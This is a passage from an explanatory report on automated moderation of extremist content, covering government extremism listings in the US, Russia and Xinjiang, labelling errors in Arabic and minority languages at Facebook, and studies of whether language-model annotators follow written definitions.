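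The order has less direct legal effect on platforms than the British ban. The United States has a statutory list of foreign terrorist organisations but no comparable domestic list, and the order didn't make it a crime to praise antifascism. But in November 2025 the State Department announced terrorist designations for four antifa-linked groups in Germany, Italy and Greece. Because these are foreign designations, the four groups fall into Tier 1 under Meta's published policy.

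Meta also changed its rules on violence and incitement in spring 2026. According to internal documents reviewed by The Intercept, a post containing the word "antifa" may now break the rules if it also contains a "content-level threat signal". Some signals are direct, such as a statement about bringing a weapon to an event. Others include any picture of a weapon, "military language", and references to arson, theft, vandalism, or historical or recent violence. Applied literally, the rule could cover a photograph of armed police at an antifascist march, or a post comparing today's antifascists with soldiers of the Second World War.

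Two of these signals resemble ones that Meta's Oversight Board rejected in 2024 as too broad for posts containing *shaheed*. A classifier could detect the word and a weapon quite accurately and still flag the photograph of the march, and the error would come from the rule.

The Intercept describes the written rule but doesn't report any posts removed under it or show that software enforces it. Meta confirmed part of the change by pointing to a March transparency report, which mentions removing "QAnon and Antifa content" with threat signals but doesn't define the signals. Meta's public standard, *Violence and incitement*, did not contain the word "antifa" in August 2026. It is also unclear whether the White House influenced the change. Meta did not respond when asked whether it had discussed the rule with the administration, and it had already restricted antifa alongside QAnon, a right-wing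 conspiracy movement, in 2020.

A better-documented automated error affected another American protest movement on 17 October 2026, when Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity, then said the next day that its security software had detected an AI tool rapidly reading profiles and posts and had wrongly taken the account down. If that explanation is right, the suspension did not involve an extremism rule or designation, despite its timing.

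### Russia's extremism listings

Russian law doesn't require a group to have used or promoted violence to be declared extremist. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and his network of regional offices extremist. Prosecutors said the organisations used liberal slogans as cover for destabilising the country and changing its constitutional order. Navalny's allies said the authorities wanted to keep them out of that September's parliamentary election. The court held the hearing in private, so the public couldn't examine the evidence.

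Soon after the extremism ruling, in July 2021, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked 49 websites linked to Navalny. On the first day of the election, Apple and Google removed his team's app from their Russian stores. The app recommended the candidate best placed to beat the ruling party in each district. Apple cited the ruling in explaining the removal to the developers, and news organisations reported that officials had threatened the companies' local staff with prosecution. These are documented removals of peaceful political content, but company managers acting under threat decided to remove the app.

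In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, after the justice ministry claimed that it showed signs of inciting social and religious discord. No organisation of that name exists, so the ban can apply to almost anyone the authorities associate with it. Human rights groups said the ruling in effect outlawed public support for gay and transgender people. Within months, courts were punishing people for displaying rainbow symbols. A classifier that follows such a listing would treat these common symbols as evidence of extremism, even in a profile picture.

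Russia also runs its own detection software. In February 2023, Reuters reported, a centre under Roskomnadzor announced Oculus, a system that searches images and videos for extremist content, calls to unauthorised gatherings and "LGBT propaganda". The centre said Oculus could process more than 200,000 images a day, compared with about 100 that its staff had previously checked by hand. Officials can then seek to have the material it finds removed or blocked. The centre's statements don't show how accurate Oculus is or which blocked posts it detected.

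Since September 2025, Russians can be fined for deliberately searching for material on the official list of extremist works, even if they never post anything. That November, the Supreme Court designated Navalny's foundation, already ruled extremist, a terrorist organisation.

### The phone-search list in Xinjiang

The clearest documented case of automated flagging comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In May 2023 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a leaked police list of about 50,000 audio files, videos and images that the authorities considered "violent and terrorist". Police used software to search residents' phones for these files. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, they carried out nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, the regional capital.

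The searches found more than 1,000 different listed files on about 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch examined information about the matched files and concluded that 57 per cent appeared to be common religious material, including readings from the Quran. Some others contained violence or calls for it. The organisation also found political material on the wider list, including a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. A match could lead to interrogation, which is far more serious than having a post deleted.

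Only about one phone in 860 contained a match, which would look like a very low flag rate in a report on the software's performance. Matching files against a fixed list is technically simple, and the software could have flagged a Quran recitation without confusing it with an ISIS video, because the recitation was on the list.

Chinese authorities say their measures in Xinjiang respond to terrorism and prevent further attacks. Earlier attacks included one on a street market in Urumqi in 2014 that killed dozens of people. Human Rights Watch argues that the authorities treat peaceful religious practice and expression as violent extremism. Regional rules from 2017 support that criticism, since they count "abnormal" beards and face veils as signs of extremism. The data on phone searches covers one city in 2017 and 2018, so it doesn't establish how the police search phones today.

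### What a platform can do

When a government lists an organisation as extremist, a platform can choose to comply only in that country. X took this approach in Britain in May 2026, according to Ofcom (2026). It promised to withhold access there to an account if users report it for illegal terrorist content and X finds that a banned organisation runs it. The promise does not cover the accounts of people who only praise such an organisation.

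Local compliance stops one government from deciding what people elsewhere can read, but it does not help people in that government's own country. If reviewers add a locally illegal image to a global matching bank, or use it to train a global classifier, the platform may start removing similar posts in countries where they are legal. Posts removed only because of a local listing therefore need their own label and should stay out of shared training data.

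Demanding a court order for each item can filter out informal pressure and careless requests. It is most useful where courts are independent and examine the actual post. During protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025, X publicly objected to Turkish orders to block more than 700 accounts belonging to journalists, politicians, students and others, but it still withheld some activists' accounts in Turkey. In Britain, a platform that waited for a court to rule on every post could breach its duties under the Online Safety Act, which include judging for itself whether there are reasonable grounds to consider a post illegal.

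Whether a platform complies with a government's request or refuses, it can publish the request and tell users which law or listing led to any removal, unless the law forbids this. It should also record the listing behind each removal in a form that engineers can search. If the Supreme Court overturns the ban on Palestine Action, a platform with such records could find the affected posts, restore them and cancel the penalties. Without such records, it would be unable to say how many posts it had wrongly removed, as Facebook was after the Öcalan case.

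A platform can most easily refuse to remove a listed group's posts when the listing imposes no legal duty. An American platform can leave up peaceful posts about antifa without breaking the September 2025 order, though it may face political pressure. In Russia, refusing could have exposed employees to prosecution and led the government to block the service, cutting off other dissidents who relied on it. A company that wants the option to refuse should decide where to base its staff and store its users' data before a government makes such a threat.

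## Labels from human reviewers: Arabic dialects and minority languages

Engineers also train classifiers on a platform's records of past removals. Training treats a post marked as violating the same way whether or not the reviewer understood it, so the classifier learns from reviewers' misreadings too. Engineers who test the classifier on other decisions by the same reviewers will find that its output matches those decisions, and may conclude that it works well.

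The damage depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions estimates the chance that a reviewer would call a post a violation, which can be very different from the chance that it is one. For posts of a given kind, a well-fitted classifier's score will be roughly

score ≈ p × r + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of those posts that break the rule, r is the share of the violations that reviewers recognise, and f is the share of the permitted posts that they wrongly mark as violations.

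Suppose 2 per cent of posts mourning the dead in a certain dialect break the rule. If reviewers who speak the dialect recognise 90 per cent of those and wrongly mark 5 per cent of the rest, the score is about 0.07. If the reviewers don't know the dialect and mistake a common phrase of condolence for praise of militants, they might wrongly mark 80 per cent of the permitted posts, and the score would rise to 0.80. Human review began at 0.7 in the example of the student's funeral photograph, so these posts would go into the queue, where the same reviewers would probably mark them as violations again. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help. Careless mistakes spread evenly across all kinds of posts do less harm, because they raise every score a little and leave their order mostly unchanged.

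### Who reviewed the Arabic posts

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, draws on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Facebook left most moderation to outside firms with offices in cities such as Casablanca and Essen. The firms didn't sponsor visas for their Arabic teams, so they hired locally, and most of the reviewers were Moroccan. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and speakers of some can't understand speakers of others. The Casablanca office claimed in a survey that it could handle all of them. In one case, reviewers wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90 per cent of the time. Iraq had the region's highest volume of reported hate speech, but according to one document, reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect was "close to non-existent".

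Some of the bad labels came from Facebook's policy rather than from reviewers misunderstanding a dialect. Mai el-Mahdy, who worked on Arabic moderation at Facebook until 2017, told AP that the company treated people as supporters of militants if they posted about militant activity without clearly condemning it. Even a reviewer with perfect Arabic who applied that policy would have produced training examples that equated reporting with support.

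Users' caution can make the training data worse. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza who repeatedly lost his Facebook page, learned to avoid the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and to put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. If enough journalists do this, the training data will contain fewer permitted posts that use these words normally, and the classifier will associate the words with violations more strongly than it should.

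### The 77 per cent figure

The best-known figure on Facebook's Arabic moderation, a 77 per cent error rate, comes from the same documents, but news organisations disagree about whether algorithms or people made the errors. Wired attributed them to algorithms and carried a denial from Facebook. AP attributes them to people. The shorter version of its story, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, says moderators flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 per cent of the time. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities*, which summarises a Politico report, also blames moderators.

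The errors probably came from moderators rather than software. AP gives the figure while describing the Moroccan teams, and it resembles the 90 per cent error rate on the Egyptian posts. Software has also been blamed too quickly before. Facebook said its algorithms had caused the #AlAqsa block, but BSR later traced it to a contractor's employee. However, AP doesn't report how many posts Facebook examined or how it chose them, so the attribution remains uncertain.

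The 77 per cent is more plausible as a share of flags than as a share of harmless posts. The table shows how much the two readings differ if people publish a million Arabic posts, 1,000 of them support terrorism, and Facebook catches 690 of those.

| | 77% of harmless posts flagged | 77% of flags wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 769,230 | 2,310 |
| Violating posts flagged | 690 | 690 |
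| False positive rate | 77% | 0.23% |
| Precision | 0.1% | 23% |

The first interpretation cannot be true, because no human workforce could have read as many posts as it requires. Under the second, Facebook was usually wrong when it flagged a post, but it flagged very few of all posts.

The figure could also mean that moderators wrongly flagged 77 per cent of the harmless posts in their queue, which contained only posts that software or other users had already singled out. If they also caught 90 per cent of the violations, 46 per cent of their flags would be wrong in a queue where half the posts were harmless, and 89 per cent would be wrong in a queue where 90 per cent were harmless.

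The 77 per cent probably covers only part of Arabic moderation, such as terrorism decisions or one team's work. According to the documents, Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong, so the error rate among all Arabic removals should be lower than that, unless the staff who handled the appeals made the same mistakes.

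If engineers trained a classifier on flags of that quality, 770 of every 1,000 examples labelled "violating" would be harmless. A classifier that reproduced the reviewers' decisions exactly would have 100 per cent precision measured against their labels, but only 23 per cent of the content it flagged would actually be violating.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In September 2021, the Oversight Board called for an independent examination of whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR conducted it from that month to April 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine. BSR used the data mainly to check what it had learned from interviews and considered the numbers too unreliable to publish, so its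 report gives the direction of each difference but not its size. The Intercept (2022) wrote that Meta had deleted Arabic posts about the violence at a "far greater rate" than Hebrew ones, but BSR's published findings do not support a claim that strong.

BSR found that Meta over-enforced its rules on Arabic content more than on Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of people who speak each language. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a significantly higher rate than Hebrew ones before anyone reported them. BSR attributed the difference in detection largely to the rules on listed groups and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

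Using a classifier in only one language can cause unequal harm even if the classifier is as accurate as human reviewers. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers. Software and user reports lead to 1,000 removals of Arabic posts, user reports alone lead to 200 removals of Hebrew posts, and a fifth of the removals in each language are wrong. Arabic speakers then lose 200 permitted posts and Hebrew speakers lose 40. BSR's per-user finding is good evidence that Arabic speakers suffered more of the mistakes, but it doesn't establish that decisions about Arabic posts were less reliable.

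BSR judged that Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the training labels were likely to reproduce the errors of reviewers who lacked the language skills and cultural knowledge. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew reviewers were likely to understand both the language and the context, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. These are plausible inferences rather than measurements, and BSR asked Meta to investigate them. Meta also had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers for the number of cases, which rose as much as tenfold on peak days, so any training labels from those weeks came from people under severe pressure.

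Internal interviews and documents suggested that under-enforcement was greater in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Meta had no measure of under-enforcement, so this finding is less certain than the one about Arabic. BSR also found that Meta had removed permitted posts from some Israeli accounts.

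BSR classed these differences as unintentional bias, in which neutral policies and processes affect some people more than others. It had no "ground truth" for how much enforcement there should have been in Israel and Palestine, because Meta estimated the prevalence of violating content for whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, rather than individual countries.

### What Meta changed

Meta (2022) announced alongside BSR's findings that it had launched a Hebrew classifier. It warned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages, because training them takes large amounts of text. BSR had also asked Meta to consider building a classifier for specific Arabic dialects. Meta said it was experimenting with one, but the tool it described would identify a post's dialect to help send it to the right reviewer, which doesn't make the software that detects violations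 more accurate in Palestinian Arabic.

The routing system went into use in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis. It detects a post's dialect and prioritizes moderators who are likely to understand it. In its final update, from December 2025, Meta counts this recommendation as complete and says it expects fewer errors, but it publishes no error rates from before or after the change and doesn't mention relabelling old decisions. Better routing improves new labels, but a classifier trained partly on older ones may keep making the old mistakes.

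In August 2024, The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024) described a Guardian report based on internal documents and a former employee's account. According to excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the documents showed that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew enforcement. Meta replied that it measured accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. Two months later, civil society groups wrote to Meta in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) that it had done too little about the disproportionate moderation of Palestine-related content. Outsiders can't tell who is right without published error rates by language.

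### A second opinion on 448 deleted posts

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) tested Facebook's decisions on 448 Arabic posts that users said it had deleted. Of these posts, 82 per cent were about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post twice, first against a summary of Facebook's rules and then according to their own opinion. They didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had removed them. To stay in the study, they had to judge at least 80 per cent of 50 control posts correctly.

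Annotators found no violation in 59.4 per cent of the 4,480 judgements they made under the rules. When they gave their own opinion, they opposed removal in 71.2 per cent of judgements. At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53 per cent of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33 per cent. They were more evenly divided on the remaining posts.

The way the researchers found the posts limits what these numbers can show about Facebook. On 23 May 2021, during a public campaign against the company, one of them published a survey on his own Facebook account, which had around 10,000 followers. Other users shared it more than 1,300 times. Only 4 per cent of the responses came from Palestine, compared with 44 per cent from Egypt, and 93 per cent of participants called Facebook "highly biased". People who felt wronged had more reason to take part. If 10 per cent of Facebook's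 deletions were wrong, and a tenth of the wronged users responded but only a hundredth of the others did, 53 per cent of the posts collected would be wrongful deletions. The study also can't provide a false positive rate, because it contains no posts that Facebook left up.

The annotators' disagreements with Facebook have different causes. One deleted post, in translation, said "Ignorant Muslim woman means ignorant nation. Seek knowledge". Magdy and colleagues suggest that an algorithm mistook this call for women's education for hate speech. Another post asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, and none of the ten annotators personally wanted it removed. Yassin founded Hamas, and Facebook's rule at the time banned praise of listed people, so a reviewer could have removed the post by applying the rule as intended. The annotators saw a one-sentence summary of that rule and no list of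 names. Some of the 59.4 per cent therefore reflects disagreement with the rule or the list and is not evidence of bad labelling. Such disagreement could affect the result considerably, because posts about the "Palestinian resistance", including Hamas and its armed wing, made up 41 per cent of the collection.

However, the annotators mostly agreed that posts attacking Jews, Indians or Arab atheists broke the rules. They weren't simply defending their own side, which makes their judgements about the other posts more credible.

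### When trained annotators disagree

Even annotators who know the language often disagree about extremism. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the study of deleted posts, kappa was 0.52 for judgements under Facebook's rules and 0.37 for personal opinions, so written rules helped but left a lot of disagreement.

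In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) found lower agreement in some of the data for COUNTER, a collection of about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic for training detectors of radical content. A contractor labelled all the posts, then two trained linguists relabelled the French posts and many of the English ones. Kappa for a post's level of radicalisation was 0.50 in French and 0.26 in English, and for how strongly it called for action it was 0.43 and 0.13. The researchers had deliberately given the linguists room for interpretation, which would have lowered agreement in both languages. Both linguists were native French speakers fluent in English, so the gap between languages may partly reflect the difficulty of judging slang and allusion in a second language. The English posts were also cruder and more violent, which could explain the gap too, and the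 study can't separate the two explanations.

These disagreements also affected the classifiers' test scores. A model trained on the contractor's French labels scored 66 out of 100 when tested against more of the contractor's labels, on a measure that balances precision and recall across categories. Its score fell to 53 against the labels chosen by a majority of the contractor and the two linguists, a drop that a company would have missed if it had tested only against the contractor's labels.

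Nobody relabelled the Arabic posts, so there is no comparable estimate of how contestable their labels are. The Arabic part of COUNTER is also mainly about jihadism, while the English and French parts are mainly about the far right, so a classifier trained on all three could learn to associate Arabic itself with jihadism. Riabi and colleagues define radical content as expressing a radical perspective "in opposition to a political, social, or religious system", which could include a peaceful call to abolish a monarchy. Even annotators who agreed perfectly on how to apply that definition would label some dissent as radical.

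### Languages with few labels

A language with millions of speakers can still be a minority language in a company's training data. According to an internal Facebook report from January 2021, the company had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Dari or Pashto, the two main languages of Afghanistan. It also lacked the bank of local slurs and code words that it used elsewhere to build filters. In the Middle East, its list of words for flagging posts about the abuse of domestic workers didn't include Tagalog, which many of those workers speak. MultiLingual compared the gaps in Facebook's moderation with numbers of speakers and found that the neglected languages weren't always the smallest and included Hindi, which has about 615 million speakers.

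Most of these cases involve abuse that Facebook missed, and they don't show how often it removed peaceful posts in the same languages. But the shortage of labels makes both kinds of error more likely once a company builds a classifier. Suppose it has 300 examples of violating posts in a small language, all labelled by two people, and one of them believes that anyone who displays a certain regional flag supports armed separatists. Her mistake could affect half of the examples, whereas the same mistake by one of a hundred reviewers of English posts would affect about one in a hundred.

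Companies can try to fill the gap by training one model on several languages, so that it applies what it learned from a well-covered language to a poorly covered one. Riabi and colleagues' results suggest some caution. Their model scored lower when English, French and Arabic shared the final layer, which turns the model's analysis of a post into a verdict, than when each language had its own. The difference was about eight points in French and three in English and Arabic, although the Arabic scores varied too much between training runs for a three-point difference to mean much. A separate layer needs labelled examples in its own language, so it offers little help where there are almost none.

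### A better labelling procedure

The company should identify a post's language and dialect before anyone labels it, and send it to reviewers who have passed a test in that dialect. It shouldn't rely on reviewers or contractors to assess themselves, as the claims of the Casablanca office show. The test should include posts about mourning, news of attacks and political slogans, because a reviewer can read a dialect fluently and still misjudge such posts.

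At least two people should label each training example without seeing the classifier's score or each other's answer. They should record which clause of the rule the post breaks and, if the violation depends on a designation, which listing it relies on. Engineers could then remove the affected examples when a rule or list changes. If two qualified reviewers disagree, policy staff should decide whether one has misread the post or the rule is unclear. An unclear rule needs rewriting, and until then the disputed posts shouldn't be used as examples of violations.

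Some of the posts should come from a random sample of everything published in each dialect, whether or not it was flagged. This would provide part of the ground truth that BSR lacked. Random samples are an inefficient way to find terrorist content, because if one post in 1,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten violations. They are much better at capturing ordinary speech, which the training data often lacks. To measure precision, the company can draw a separate random sample from the posts it flagged. Four hundred posts per dialect would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points, provided that the people checking them understand the dialect and didn't produce the training labels.

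The company should treat old decisions the same way, starting with those made during crises and those made by reviewers who didn't know the dialect. It should relabel a sample, then discard or redo any group with a high error rate before training the next model. It can't rely on appeals to find the mistakes. Only 16 of the 448 deleted posts that Magdy and colleagues collected came from users who had successfully appealed their restrictions.

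This procedure is slow and expensive. Getting a second opinion on every post would halve the number of examples that the same reviewers could label. A company could save effort by reserving double labelling for posts on which reviewers often disagree and for dialects with high error rates. Where it can't find enough qualified reviewers for a language, it can still use a classifier to queue posts for review, but it shouldn't let the software delete them. Some terrorist posts in that language would then stay up longer while they wait for a reviewer.

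## Language models as labellers: do they follow the written definition?

A company that can't find enough qualified reviewers can have a language model label posts instead. Engineers can use these labels to moderate posts directly or to train a smaller classifier. The labels are cheap, but they look the same whether or not the model applied the written definition. During training, a model learns how people use the word "extremism", and most people use it without the exclusions that a careful rule contains. A model that relied on the word alone could label a separatist party's election leaflet as extremist even if the rule expressly permits such leaflets.

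Political scientists have studied this problem closely because they use language models to turn news reports into data on protests and violence. Much of the evidence therefore comes from news articles rather than social media posts.

### What counts as a protest

Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word, from the precise version a researcher decides to measure. A researcher can give a model only the label name ("Is this a protest?"), add a general, dictionary-style definition, or write a stipulated definition that settles the difficult cases. The table shows how four codebooks (sets of coding instructions) settle some of these cases.

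| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting | Excluded | Excluded (minimum of three) | Included by implication | Included |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as a riot | Included |
| Labour strike | Included | Excluded | Included as a subtype | Not recorded |
| Hunger strike | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included as a subtype | Not mentioned |

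Each project defined "protest" for a different purpose, so no single definition is the correct one. The same is true of extremism, where definitions differ on, for example, whether peaceful separatists count as extremists.

People who label texts by hand tend to ask about what a definition leaves unclear, such as whether strikes count as protests or how many people make a protest. A model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label with no sign that these questions are unsettled, a risk that Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". Their simulations also show that a more accurate model doesn't correct the bias that an incomplete definition causes.

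### Swapping the definition

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of whether models use the definition they are given. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled the same texts several times, with only the definition in the prompt changing. The 25 competing definitions came from published codebooks and studies and covered six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. For each text, a model could answer "include", "exclude" or, if the text lacked a fact the definition required, "indeterminate".

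Any change of wording might alter some labels, so the researchers also paraphrased some of the definitions without changing their rules. For two prompts d and d′, they calculated

disagreement(d, d′) = texts labelled differently under d and d′ ÷ texts labelled under both

Definition sensitivity is the average disagreement over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept. The paraphrase floor is the average disagreement over pairs of wordings of the same definition. For terrorism, four definitions gave six pairs, and one definition with two paraphrases gave three pairs of wordings. The texts were news articles that the researchers collected for the assassination test. The last two rows of the table give the range across the four definitions.

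| Terrorism | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition sensitivity | 41.1% | 22.1% | 38.8% |
| Paraphrase floor | 13.8% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| Sensitivity ÷ floor | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Articles labelled terrorism | 8.7–23.2% | 11.9–28.3% | 29.0–52.5% |
| Articles labelled indeterminate | 17.1–71.2% | 8.2–20.9% | 10.7–47.0% |

A new definition of "terrorism" changed two to three times as many labels as a paraphrase did, so the models were not relying on the word alone. For the other five concepts, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a paraphrase in every model.

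Individual changes mostly made sense too. One article reported that gunmen had shot dead an army general outside his home and a new militant group had claimed responsibility. All three models labelled this terrorism under a definition that doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. They rejected that label under one in which the main victims are generally civilians, and each cited the general's military role. The models' labels also changed when the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records US protests, dropped strikes from its definition. Gemma moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

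Much of the change involved the "indeterminate" label. Gemma gave that label to 17 per cent of the articles under one definition of terrorism and 71 per cent under another, so at least 54 per cent of its labels differed between the two. This is reasonable, since news reports often omit facts that a definition requires. Social media posts are usually shorter and omit more.

The size of the effect also depends on the texts. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases among the assassination articles but drew the hate speech texts at random. Definition sensitivity for the hate speech texts was only 2.9 to 5.0 per cent, partly because the models labelled hardly any of them as hate speech under any definition. A platform that tested its model on random posts would probably get a similarly low figure, because almost all of them would be permitted under any plausible rule.

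### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

On these articles, rewording a definition of terrorism changed more than one label in ten. Suppose a policy team edits the wording of its rule, without meaning to change the policy, before a model labels 100,000 borderline posts. At the same rates, 11,000 to 14,000 labels would change. Some posts would go from permitted to violating, and the people who wrote them couldn't have predicted it by reading the rule.

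Some of Sonnet's label changes were unrelated to wording. When the researchers repeated identical prompts on batches covering terrorism and two other concepts, Sonnet reproduced 94 per cent of 149 labels. They ran Gemma and Qwen with random variation switched off, so those models' floors reflect the paraphrases themselves. The terrorism floor rests on a single definition, and a different one might give a higher or lower floor. The researchers paraphrased two definitions of protest, and Sonnet's floor was 16.5 per cent for one and 7.6 per cent for the other.

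The language models Gemma and Qwen correctly answered 83 and 86 of 88 questions about what the definitions of terrorism and three other concepts required. The models had more trouble applying definitions consistently. Two definitions of assassination were identical except that the stricter one required the target to die, so every article that met the stricter definition also met the broader one. Yet the models left out, under the broader definition, between 4.5 and 9.6 per cent of the articles they had included under the stricter one.

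The study shows that the models respond to definitions. It can't show how often they apply them correctly, because it has no correct answers to compare the labels with.

### Swapping or hiding the name

All four definitions of terrorism described something that most people would recognise as terrorism. Halterman and Keith (2024) tested what happens when a label's name and its definition conflict. In *Codebook LLMs*, they proposed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook and ran them on small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) that are now well out of date. In one test, they added a note that a category did not apply to any document mentioning an elephant, then inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. The models did poorly on this test, and they also did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1 or swapped names between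 definitions.

The researchers also read a sample of one model's answers. The model had labelled one event a rally, apparently because the article's first sentence used that word, although the event met the definition of a demonstration. It had also put a sentence supporting education funding under welfare, despite an instruction that the welfare category "excludes education". Mistakes like these would be serious under the draft rule on promoting terrorism, because it protects protests, strikes and mourning largely through exclusions.

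He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, ran similar tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their codebook had 15 categories that depended on fine distinctions. For example, a hunger strike was a threat if someone announced it, a protest if it took place and a concession if the striker ended it. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

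F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models could clearly use written definitions when the categories had neutral names. Their F1, averaged over the categories with larger ones counting for more, was between 0.52 and 0.63 with the definitions and only 0.15 with a few labelled examples instead. When the researchers shuffled the original names among the definitions, F1 fell below 0.20 for every method they tried. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffled prompts still contained some of the original names in their instructions and definitions. The models therefore received contradictory guidance, so the drop can't be attributed to the shuffled names alone.

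Reversing the order of the categories also changed 21 per cent of the labels under the most detailed codebook, although accuracy barely moved (from 61.9 to 62.5 per cent). A company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed that many posts had received different labels.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) describes another experiment that reassigned definitions to different names, then counted whether each answer matched the original name or the definition. On reports of American protests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the original name 56 per cent of the time and the name now attached to the matching definition 11 per cent of the time. Most of its remaining answers matched neither. In a smaller test, a 70-billion-parameter model followed the definition somewhat more often, at 25 per cent, but still gave the original name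 57 per cent of the time.

Training the models on past human labels didn't reliably make them follow the written definitions either. It increased agreement with the original names in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but clearly increased agreement with the reassigned definitions in only one, by 2 points. The trained models also scored higher on ordinary accuracy tests, so a company could easily mistake better imitation of its old decisions for better use of its current rule.

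Examples in the prompt strongly influenced the models' labels. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the reassigned definitions, F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.40. For example, if Meta narrowed a rule by replacing "praise" with "glorification" in a model's instructions but kept showing it old removals for praise, the model would probably keep applying much of the old rule. The risk is especially high for systems that look up similar past cases for each new post. On two of the three datasets, copying the most common label among the retrieved cases produced 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement that a model gained from seeing them.

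### When the codebook is at fault

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined the errors that a 70-billion-parameter model made with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. The model did worst on the category "Other", labelling 30 per cent of those reports as assassinations. Replacing the category names with codes such as L001 lowered its score for "Other", so a misleading name was not the cause.

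The researchers traced the problem to the codebook, under which annotators were to use "assassination" when "a body is found with bullet wounds", even without any sign that the killers had singled out the victim. The entry for "Other" gave few criteria for what belonged in it. After Tai and Li rewrote both entries, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on reports they had not used to diagnose the problem.

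Human annotators were also sometimes inconsistent, labelling some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses as attacks on civilians and nearly identical reports as attacks on combatants. Rewriting the codebook until a model reproduced both decisions would have made the codebook worse.

People also struggle to apply a codebook from its written instructions alone. Tai and Li cite a different codebook, for politicians' claims of credit. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Independent coders using only the published version reached about 0.43. The original team had probably developed conventions that it never wrote down, and a model can't follow those either.

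### Why the results differ

Mamaev and colleagues moved the boundary of a familiar concept, for example by specifying whether killing a soldier counts as terrorism. The experiments with reassigned names required models to use a familiar word for something else entirely, as if "riot" now meant "assassination". A model could well handle moved boundaries fairly well and reassigned names badly. Platforms mostly need models to handle moved boundaries, but a narrow definition of "extremism" can be far enough from ordinary usage to cause some of the same errors as a reassigned name.

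Most of the models that stuck to the original names were also older and smaller than the three that Mamaev and colleagues used, so some of the contrast may reflect progress in the models. It's unclear how much, because none of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same current models.

In a study of toxic language, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models definitions of varying breadth and compared the models' verdicts with human labels. The models responded to the wording of the definitions. Narrow definitions, such as those requiring an attack on a group's race or religion, made them flag 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments than people had, while most of the broad ones made them flag 9 to 13 points more.

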